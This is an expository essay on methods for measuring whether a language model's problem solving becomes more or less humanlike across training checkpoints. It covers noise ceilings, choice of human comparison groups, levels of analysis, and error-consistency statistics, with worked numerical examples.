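# Measuring how humanlike a model's problem solving is across training

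## Training stages and the kinds of similarity that can be measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers train it in stages. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the network predicts trillions of tokens of mostly human-written text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) to improve the predictions. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Pretraining rewards imitation of human text, but this kind of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so it could move the model away from human ways of solving problems.

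Some developers hope that reinforcement learning will lead models to reason in ways humans don't. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argued that making a model replicate human examples caps its performance and keeps it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting directly after pretraining. It rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout, but did not constrain how the model reasoned. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning grew longer as it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. The reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

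It is unclear whether any of this departs from human thinking, since people also check their work. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), suggests that the model may mix languages because its pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. To settle the question, researchers would need a measure of similarity to people and copies of the model from before and after the training in question.

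### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow an exam question with an answer or with more exam questions.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on example prompts paired with answers. The model still learns by imitation, but from a much narrower set of texts, and often a stronger model writes the answers instead of a person.

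Preference training pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, a simpler method that is now common, trains the language model directly on the compared pairs.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't need a rater. For each question, DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 16 attempts, and a program scored them. Training then subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and made above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable. A muddled argument that ends in the right number gets the same accuracy reward as a clear one. The stages after pretraining are collectively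 called post-training.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point during training. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, released six checkpoints of one 16-billion-parameter model, saved after pretraining, after a shorter "midtraining" on science and reasoning material, after an extension to longer documents (the final base model), and then after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all the intermediate checkpoints, along with the training data. They also trained variants by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers can give each of these checkpoints the same test, which they can't do with a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights private.

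The training stages don't separate human material from everything else, so even a base model, the closest available thing to an imitator of people, doesn't imitate only people. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working, before its final answer) into Olmo 3's midtraining data, so the base model had seen worked "thinking" before post-training began. DeepSeek-AI used only web pages and e-books for pretraining, but found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

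Post-training can also make a model's reasoning more humanlike. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI built DeepSeek-R1, whose output was easier to read. Its training began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, humanlike style. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, although this slightly reduced its performance.

### How far reinforcement learning can move a model

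There is a serious argument that reinforcement learning cannot move a model very far from where it started. Most versions penalise the model for departing from a reference copy, usually the starting model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe the result as redistributing probability among outputs the model could already produce. In one experiment, they rewarded models only for writing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, because it almost never received the reward.

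On this account, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers would mostly select among habits that the model picked up from human text. But Clay and colleagues found that a reward with partial credit for near misses can teach behaviour that the starting model practically never shows. The constraint that keeps a model close to its starting version can also be weak. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, because a model can diverge far from where it began over thousands of steps. The quotation task is also a toy problem, chosen because its probabilities are easy to measure.

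Training could make a model's problem solving less humanlike even if it only changed how often the model uses methods it already has. Suppose that one person in fifty solves a certain kind of puzzle by exhaustive enumeration, and that training leads the model to use this method nineteen times out of twenty. The model has learned no new method, but it no longer solves these puzzles as people typically do. We therefore can't tell from how training works whether a model's problem solving will remain humanlike, and have to measure it.

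### What researchers can compare

Several measures need only answers. Error consistency measures whether a model and people fail on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would imply. Researchers can also rerun psychology experiments on the model to see whether a change that shifts people's answers, such as a different wording of the same choice, shifts the model's answers in the same direction and by a similar amount. Or they can show the model what a participant saw and record how much probability it assigns to the participant's response. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to people's responses, so a lower score means better behavioural fit.

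Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used this forecasting method in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* and found that post-training lowers behavioural fit. They call this fit behavioural alignment and distinguish it from the more familiar sense of alignment, compliance with human preferences and values. The distinction applies to every measure of this kind, because a model could forecast human mistakes very well without sharing any human goal, or have good values but reason very differently from people.

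Researchers can compare people and a model on difficulty and effort. They measure difficulty by how many people solve each problem and by the model's error rate, and effort by how long people take and the length of the model's reasoning trace. The two are similar in this respect if the problems that are hard or slow for people also lead to more errors or longer reasoning traces from the model.

Brain alignment compares models and people by their internal activity instead of their behaviour. People read, listen or watch while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and the model processes the same material. Researchers then fit a simple function from the model's internal activity to the recordings and test how well it predicts recordings not used in the fitting.

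The remaining measures depend mainly on the text of the reasoning trace. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the trace. Strategy classification sorts solutions by method, such as working backwards from the goal or trying cases one by one, and compares how often people and models use each. Researchers can sometimes infer a strategy from the pattern of answers or moves alone, which helps when a trace is missing or may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

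These measures can disagree because they observe different things. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) gives a small example with DeepSeek-R1, now an old model, on a task in which players combine elements to discover new ones. The model came near human-level performance, but a larger share of its attempts than of people's were new combinations that failed, which suggests less effective exploration. Its score therefore looked more humanlike than its behaviour. Measures can also disagree when a reasoning trace is easy for a schoolchild to follow but describes a method that schoolchildren wouldn't choose.

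### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model's predictions would not correlate at 1 with what people did, because human data are noisy. Another sample of participants, or the same participants on another day, would give somewhat different results, and no model can predict this random variation. The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could reach given this variation. It is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.52, for example, is good without knowing the noise ceiling.

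The usual way to estimate it goes back to 1910, when the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown were dealing with the unreliability of mental tests. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) gives the full derivation, but an invented example is enough to show how the method works.

Say that a group of people attempt a hundred puzzles, and researchers want a model to predict the share who solve each one. They split the people at random into two halves, compute the shares separately in each half, and find that the two sets of figures correlate at *r* = 0.60. This means that 60% of the variance in either half's figures is signal, real differences between puzzles that would turn up again, and 40% is noise. Pooling the halves keeps the signal and cuts the noise variance in half, from 40 parts to 20. The signal's share of the total is now 60 out of 80,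 or 0.75. That is the reliability of the full data, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the same figure directly:

2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75

The highest correlation a perfect model could reach with the human data is the square root of the reliability, which is √0.75, or about 0.87. Noise in both halves of the human data lowers the correlation between them, while a perfect model has no noise of its own, so only the noise in the human data lowers its correlation. A model at 0.52 therefore reaches 0.52 / 0.87, or 60% of this ceiling.

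With twice as many participants, the ceiling would rise to about 0.93 and the same model's raw correlation to about 0.56, which is still 60% of the ceiling. Shares of the ceiling are therefore roughly comparable between large and small studies, unlike raw scores.

*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns that the reliability is the most *variance* a perfect model could explain, so the highest correlation it could reach is the square root of the reliability. Its literature review suggests that the more common practice is to mistake the reliability itself for the highest correlation. In the example, that mistake would put the ceiling at 0.75 and raise the model's score from 60% to 69%.

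The missing noise on the model's side also explains how a model can correlate with human responses more strongly than other humans do. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), one model's predictions about ideology correlated at 0.47 with half of the human respondents, while the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.35. The model had not understood people better than people do, and its correlation was below the 0.59 or so that a perfect prediction would have reached by the square-root rule.

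Sometimes the model is noisy too, for example when its answers vary between runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) handles a similar case, in which ten variants of a network disagree somewhat, by multiplying the human reliability by the model's before taking the root. If the model in the puzzle example had a reliability of 0.80, the ceiling would drop to about 0.77 and the model's score would count as 67%.

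All of this assumes that the halves differ only by chance. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) studied recordings from different people, whose brains respond to the same film in partly different ways. In this case, the common estimators put the ceiling too low, which makes models look closer to it than they are. When researchers can establish only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues advise reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by that bound. For the puzzle model, the range would be 0.52 to 0.60. Their analysis concerns correlations with brain recordings; likelihood and error-consistency scores each need their own ceiling.

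### Drift

Even a well-normalised score describes only one checkpoint, so detecting drift, a change in the score between checkpoints, requires scoring at least two. The puzzle model's 60% would mean that post-training made it less humanlike on this measure if the base model had scored 75%, but more humanlike if the base model had scored 50%.

When both checkpoints are compared with the same human data, an error in the ceiling changes both percentages by the same factor, so it can distort the size of the drift but not its direction. This fails if one checkpoint's answers are much more variable than the other's, since the two then have different ceilings. Drift also depends on the measure. A model may lose behavioural fit while the problems keep the same order of difficulty for it.

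The available checkpoints determine how well researchers can trace a change in similarity to a particular training stage. If they have only the base and finished models, they can measure only the net effect of post-training, in which a gain from supervised fine-tuning could offset a loss from reinforcement learning. Releases such as Instella-MoE's include checkpoints from just before and after reinforcement learning, so researchers can measure the change across that stage alone.

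## Which people, and which kind of similarity, count as humanlike

Researchers who compare two checkpoints with the same human data first have to choose which people the data should come from. Psychologists often recruit university students or paid online participants, who may solve a problem differently from children, experts or people in other countries. Researchers also have to decide whether a humanlike model should share people's answers, mistakes, methods or brain processes. Two teams that choose differently can both be right even if they reach opposite conclusions about which of two checkpoints is more humanlike.

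### People from different cultures

Psychology draws most of its participants from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies, whose people are unusual by world standards. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models are skewed toward the same societies. They gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults, and collected 1,000 responses to each. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

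Atari and colleagues then correlated GPT's answers with each nation's averages. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the resemblance tended to fall as the distance grew (*r* = −0.70). The paper's abstract links this figure to cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey answers, which mostly concern values, politics and trust. It is therefore weak evidence about problem solving.

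A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant. In the triad task, participants see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two most closely related. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair things of the same category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that go together in use (hair and shampoo). Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 triads, ran the test 1,100 times, and compared the results with 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human data came from visitors to a psychology website, who may not be typical of their countries.

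Later studies have mostly confirmed the survey result. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, reports that Atari's team got nearly the same results when they repeated the analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?*, scored 64 countries and territories on each of the five WEIRD characteristics. They found that national wealth predicted resemblance to GPT-3.5 Instruct better than being Western did, and that the model represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. These follow-ups all used survey questions, so they don't retest the triad result.

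Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, also found the Western lean in all ten models that they could place on a standard map of cultural values. But the exact positions were unreliable. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. In 42% of the model-question pairs, the noise from random sampling and prompt wording was larger than the spread between models. The same problem could easily affect a comparison of checkpoints, where a shift of similar size after training may have nothing to do with the training.

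### Novices and experts

People also change how they solve problems as they gain skill. Children usually begin to add by counting on their fingers, while adults retrieve the answers to small sums from memory, as *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* describes. *Cognitive addition* (1987) found that children with normal school results clearly shifted from counting to memory between second and sixth grade. Most of the children with a learning disability in mathematics still relied on counting in sixth grade, so even a comparison with sixth graders depends on which sixth graders are chosen.

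During training, a model can become less like one group of people and more like another. Suppose that first graders answer 40% of small sums from memory and adults answer 95% that way, while a model answers 45% from memory at an earlier checkpoint and 90% at a later one. The gap between the model and first graders grows from 5 percentage points to 50, while the gap between the model and adults shrinks from 50 points to 5. A team with data only from first graders would report that training made the model less humanlike, and a team with data only from adults would report the opposite.

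Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems likely to make models less like novices and more like experts, because it rewards accuracy and experts are more accurate. If a model becomes less like novices, that is therefore weak evidence that it has departed from human cognition. Becoming less like both novices and experts would be much stronger evidence. The expert standard can also change, as it did when human Go players changed their play after strong engines appeared.

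Experts don't always show their best work, either. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a comparison between ChatGPT and physicians who answered medical questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. The physicians were writing to strangers on a forum, so their answers were probably some way below what they can do in a clinic.

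### The group or the individual

Even after researchers have chosen a population, averaging its data can badly mislead them, as a classic case from child psychology shows. For about fifteen years, psychologists widely accepted the "min model" of how first and second graders add. In this model, a child starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller one, so that 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". Solution times should therefore rise linearly with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America repeatedly found that they did.

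Siegler, in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, recounts how his 1987 experiment overturned the min model. He timed children as earlier researchers had, but also asked them how they had solved the problems. When he averaged the times over all trials, he got the familiar straight line. But the children reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies, and most children used at least three.

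Siegler then checked the children's reports against their solution times. On trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times. On trials where they reported another strategy, it always explained less than 40%. The reports were therefore largely believable. Few children consistently counted up from the larger number, although the averaged times had suggested that they did.

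Some invented figures show how the straight line survives. Let *m* be the smaller number. Say that a min trial takes 2 seconds plus 1 second per count, and that every other trial takes 5 seconds whatever the numbers are. If 36% of trials are min trials, the average time in seconds is

0.36 × (2 + *m*) + 0.64 × 5 = 3.92 + 0.36*m*

This is a perfect straight line in *m*, even though nearly two-thirds of the trials involve no counting up from the larger number.

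Averaging across people can also give a misleading picture of how they learn. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes simulations in which each learner improved along an exponential curve, but their average approximately followed a power function, which implies a different learning process. Analyzing people individually has its own problem, because one person's data are usually sparse and noisy. In *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, Estes and Maddox (2005) treat the choice between averaged and individual data as a trade-off between two sets of risks.

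A language model could reasonably be compared with at least two targets. One is the spread of behaviour in a population. Atari and colleagues aimed at this when they drew 1,000 responses per question, in effect treating GPT as a country. The other is the pattern of a single person's responses across many items. Matching the first doesn't guarantee matching the second. Binz and colleagues found that describing a participant to the model in a persona prompt did not improve its predictions of that participant's responses. The difference matters for drift because if training led a model to use the min strategy on every sum, its effort might match the children's average times better than before, but it would lose the variety that nearly every child showed.

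### Answers, errors, procedures and mechanisms

The children in Siegler's studies could reach the same answer in different ways, so their answers alone would not have shown a researcher how they solved a problem. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be analyzed, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns how a physical system, such as a brain or a computer, carries out those steps.

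Two systems can agree at one level and still differ at the next, because there is usually more than one way to do the same thing. All birds obey the same aerodynamics, as Ku and colleagues point out, but some flap and others soar. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives an example one level down, in which either a Python program on a laptop or a person with a stack of index cards could do the sorting. The two could follow identical steps with nothing physical in common.

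Shared errors are better evidence of a shared procedure than shared correct answers are, because there are many ways to be wrong and two solvers are less likely to make the same error by chance. But two solvers can also make the same error by different procedures. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36. Siegler reports that children make the same types of error when they retrieve the answer from memory. On his account, their earlier mistakes in adding led them to associate the problem with the wrong answers.

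For decades, cognitive scientists took certain human abilities as evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols according to rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks now show similar behaviour, which undermines much of that evidence. By the same reasoning, a model that behaves like people need not be using their procedure.

Asking solvers how they solved a problem doesn't fully establish which procedure they used. In a later study, Siegler and Eric Jenkins followed young children as they discovered the min strategy. Some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. A model's reasoning trace is also a report of a procedure, and it needs checking against other evidence, just as Siegler checked children's reports against solution times.

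Marr's levels also help describe what post-training changes. The training objective largely defines the problem a model learns to solve, and Ku and colleagues show that its effects can be specific. GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. People who can count to 30 don't have this trouble with 29. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has a different objective from pretraining, so it changes the model at the computational level by design. Depending on the task, this could remove either an unhumanlike quirk, such as this one, or a bias the model shared with people. We would have to test separately whether the model's procedures become more or less like ours.

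### Performance and competence

A model and a person may also behave differently because the test treats them differently. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) addresses this with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

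In one of Firestone's examples, machines had to choose from a fixed list of labels and people did not. Image-recognition networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People see only a meaningless pattern, and some researchers took this as a sign that human and machine vision are very different. But the networks could not answer "black and white bars on a swirling background". Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, showing them each image with the network's label and one or more others drawn at random from the list. People picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a critical response that analysed the data differently, still found agreement above chance. The result is modest, because agreement above chance can be far from complete, but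 it shows that the list of labels explained part of the apparent difference.

Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on humans, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Researchers could use the distinction between performance and competence to explain away any difference they don't like, so he suggests removing the suspected constraint and seeing whether the difference disappears. Sometimes the difference remains. For example, chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which makes it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the competence for human language.

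The same issue arises when comparing checkpoints. A base model may continue an exam question with more questions instead of answering it. If researchers score this as a wrong answer, they are partly measuring whether the model treats the text as a test. They need a format that elicits answers from both checkpoints, such as several solved questions followed by the new one.

A comparison can also be unfair if it idealises people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Firestone similarly argues that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly score low on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to human behaviour and brain activity.

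### Whether better-than-human accuracy is a departure

Researchers disagree about how to judge a model that is right more often than people are. Binz and colleagues think a faithful model should reproduce the errors and variance in human behaviour. They suggest that base models may capture human heuristics and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

On a measure such as negative log-likelihood, greater accuracy alone can make a model score as less similar to people. Suppose that 60% of people choose the correct one of two answers, and that a model gives this answer a probability of 0.99. The average negative log-likelihood of people's choices is then about 1.85 (in natural logarithms). A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.60 would score about 0.67, the best possible score. The first model therefore counts as less humanlike, regardless of how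 it produced its answer.

On the other hand, if people's errors come from lapses of attention or an overloaded memory, a solver without those limitations could still be thinking in a human way. Someone who does long multiplication on paper makes fewer mistakes than someone who does it in their head, and we wouldn't say that the paper had made their thinking less human. The comparison also depends on how expert the people are. Ku and colleagues describe a task in which models that reasoned step by step nearly always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. Most people don't choose this way, but a person who had learned to calculate expected values might.

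The disagreement is about whether human limits only interfere with human thinking or help determine what it is. Siegler's work provides some evidence for the second view. On 5 + 5, counting up from the larger number (the min strategy) takes half as many counts as counting from one. But young children find it harder to start counting from an arbitrary number, so they more often count from one on this problem. They use the min strategy considerably more on 9 + 1, where it takes only a tenth of the counts. The limit affects which method they choose as well as how often they make mistakes, and a solver for which all counting was equally easy would have no reason to choose as they do.

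A model that is more accurate than people performs differently from them, but it may still solve problems the way they do. Researchers can test this by comparing its errors with those of people who are about as accurate, such as experts or people given more time. If the model still makes errors in different places, its higher accuracy can't explain the difference.

### Items that no human can solve

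This remedy fails when nobody can solve the items. Everyone scores zero, so there is no human order of difficulty for the model to match and no human solution to compare with the model's. Researchers could leave such items out, on the grounds that "humanlike" has no meaning where there is no human behaviour to resemble. This is defensible, but it limits the evidence to problems people can solve, and a model could use familiar methods on those and quite different ones on harder problems.

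Alternatively, researchers can give people and models separate versions of the task, which is Firestone's third recommendation. One group found that people can recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy drops suddenly. Neural networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which seemed to show that people and networks see in fundamentally different ways. But the group had used people to select the patches. When another group used the networks to select patches, the networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

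By analogy, researchers could give people problems at the limit of human ability, give a model problems at the limit of its own, and compare how each begins to fail. However, they could then no longer compare the two item by item. Firestone also accepts that the need for different patches suggests some difference between people and networks, though he considers it less important.

People's failed attempts are useful data too. If mathematicians have worked on a problem without success, researchers can compare the mathematicians' approaches with the one that worked for the model. Researchers can also give people hints until some of them succeed, then check whether they finish the problem the same way the model did.

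## Whether models and people make the same mistakes

A person and a model that each answer 80% of a test correctly may have missed the same questions or completely different ones. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so researchers compare their answers question by question and check whether their errors overlap more or less from one checkpoint to the next.

### Error consistency

Some overlap arises by chance. If two solvers each get 80% right and their errors have nothing to do with each other, both will be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68%. Error consistency measures agreement beyond this level. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare people with image-recognition networks. They adapted Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to check whether two raters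 agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of questions on which both solvers are right or both are wrong. For solvers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂,

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means the two solvers fail on exactly the same questions. A negative κ means they tend to fail on different ones.

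In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". Sixteen standard networks classified the same pictures. People and networks both make few errors on ordinary photographs, so the researchers also used altered images, including line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network.

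CORnet-S, a network modeled on the brain's visual system, had a leading score on Brain-Score, but its errors matched people's no better (κ = 0.066). They were much closer to those of ResNet-50, a typical network (κ = 0.711).

The human figure of 0.331 serves as a rough noise ceiling for the networks' scores.

Geirhos and colleagues regard shared errors as necessary evidence of a shared strategy, but not sufficient, because different procedures can produce the same mistake, as in children's multiplication. But shared errors are necessary only when the strategy itself produces the errors. If two children both add by counting on their fingers and each loses count at random, their κ will be close to zero even though they use the same method. Error consistency is therefore most informative about mistakes that people make repeatedly.

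The measure is also noisy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed how to put confidence intervals around it. Their method randomly draws a new set of questions from the original, allowing repeats and keeping the set the same size, then recalculates κ. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 questions, which is more questions than the earlier experiments used for line drawings or silhouettes.

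Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later comparison of 52 networks with people and confirmed that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between networks could have been noise. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 questions per solver. A study of drift could apply the resampling used in the reanalysis directly to the difference between two checkpoints' κ values.

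### How rising accuracy lowers the score

Accuracy complicates most comparisons of checkpoints, but it affects error consistency especially directly. Suppose a person and an early checkpoint each get 80 of 100 questions right and share nine errors. After reinforcement learning, the model gets 98 right, and the person also missed the two it still gets wrong.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
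|---|---|---|
| Both right | 69 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Expected agreement | 0.68 | 0.788 |
| κ | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Share of the model's errors that the person also made | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The late checkpoint's errors overlap with the person's as much as they possibly can, and κ still falls by half:

κ = (0.82 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.15

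No model with 98% accuracy could have a higher κ with this person. If the model made no errors, κ would be zero. A fall in κ during training may therefore reflect only rising accuracy. In this example, the remaining errors have even become more humanlike, as the last row of the table shows.

Something similar may have affected Geirhos and colleagues' finding that, on ordinary photographs, networks with higher accuracy on a standard benchmark were less consistent with people. People and networks averaged about 96% correct on these photographs.

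One remedy is to use harder questions. Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for accuracies of around 75%, and no more than 90%. To compare models of different accuracy, they would ideally use questions that people get right half the time, because expected agreement is then 50% whatever the model's accuracy. They prove that κ in this case equals the share of the person's right and wrong responses that the model would have to copy to produce the observed agreement, if it answered the remaining questions independently.

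This makes κ easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove the limit. A model with 98% accuracy could reach a κ of at most 0.04 against a person with 50% accuracy, because it would have too few errors to share. The questions have to be hard for the late checkpoint as well, which may make them too hard for nearly all participants.

Researchers can also match accuracy by giving each checkpoint questions at a difficulty where it scores about as well as the people in the comparison. They should set the difficulty by something they know in advance, such as the number of steps in a problem, because selecting the individual questions a model missed would distort the overlap they want to measure. The two checkpoints then get different questions, however, so researchers have to measure how well people agree with each other separately for each set.

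### Comparing the wrong answers

A third remedy is to look at which wrong answers the solvers gave. Error consistency counts any question that both solvers miss as agreement, even if one answered 12 and the other 40. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure for multiple-choice questions that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and its formula has the same form as κ. The observed agreement becomes the probability that the two solvers would pick the same option, given the probability that each assigns to every option. If only the final answers are available, it is simply the share of questions with identical answers. For questions with *m* options, the expected agreement is

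*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are now the average probabilities that the solvers give to the correct option. The division reflects the fact that two solvers who are both wrong may still choose different wrong options.

If the early checkpoint's test had four options per question, expected agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or about 0.653. The score would be 0.37 if the person and the model chose the same wrong option on all nine of their shared errors, 0.19 if they did so on three, as chance would predict, and 0.11 if they never did. Error consistency would be 0.31 in all three cases.

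Goel and colleagues designed their measure to compare models with each other. Researchers could adapt it by using the share of participants who chose each option as the human probabilities. But even a model that matched these probabilities exactly would score below 1, because two answers drawn at random from the same distribution often differ, so the adapted score would need its own ceiling. The measure also still has most of the problem with accuracy, since the late checkpoint could score no higher than about 0.16.

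In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) avoid the accuracy limit by keeping only the questions that both solvers got wrong. They calculate κ on these questions, counting the solvers as agreeing when they gave the same wrong answer, and call the result misclassification agreement. They compare it to marking an exam, where two students who repeatedly choose the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding. In their experiments with images, two people or two models tended to agree on their wrong answers more than a person and a model did, which matches the pattern for error consistency.

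Misclassification agreement uses only questions that both the model and the person got wrong, which leaves few questions to score. If the early checkpoint and the person gave the same wrong answer on six of their nine shared errors, and chance would produce a match one time in three, their misclassification agreement is 0.5. The late checkpoint shares only two errors with the person, so its score can only be −0.5, 0.25 or 1. At the same rate, a test with 1,000 questions would leave only 20 shared errors. The questions that the late checkpoint and the person both missed would also be unusually hard or ambiguous, so a fairer comparison would score both checkpoints only on questions that both of them missed.

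Xu and colleagues offer a coarser measure for when researchers no longer have the individual answers. It needs only a count of how often each solver mistook one category for another, such as bears for cats.

Comparing each checkpoint with other models is also useful. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable. So if a model's errors become less like people's, they may be growing more like those of other strong models, for reasons that are not specific to its own training.

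### Everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared the errors of people and language models on simple questions about space and cause. They wrote new scenarios instead of reusing classic psychology tasks, whose answers models may have read. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must decide whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The set has 433 questions in 11 categories. Each question has two possible answers, so two solvers who both miss it have given the same wrong answer.

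The 142 participants were right 71% of the time. Of the 46 models tested, Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, fitted the human data best, although its accuracy was only 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan averaged the results within each category and question format, and across these 22 averages the model's preference for the correct answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. The match was weaker for individual questions.

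Some human errors depend on surprisingly specific details. When the scenario mentioned coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave the correct answer when it mentioned stew instead. In a set of scenarios that differed only in such details, Gemma's answers correlated with people's at 0.40. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the human errors, because when a second group saw questions again later in the session, their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60.

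Studdiford and Lupyan also investigated how the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, contributed to its human-like answers. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant details, such as whether Ali was near a painting or a mountain, while others responded to relevant relations, such as north or south. Switching off the heads that tracked irrelevant details reduced the model's match with people much more than switching off the others.

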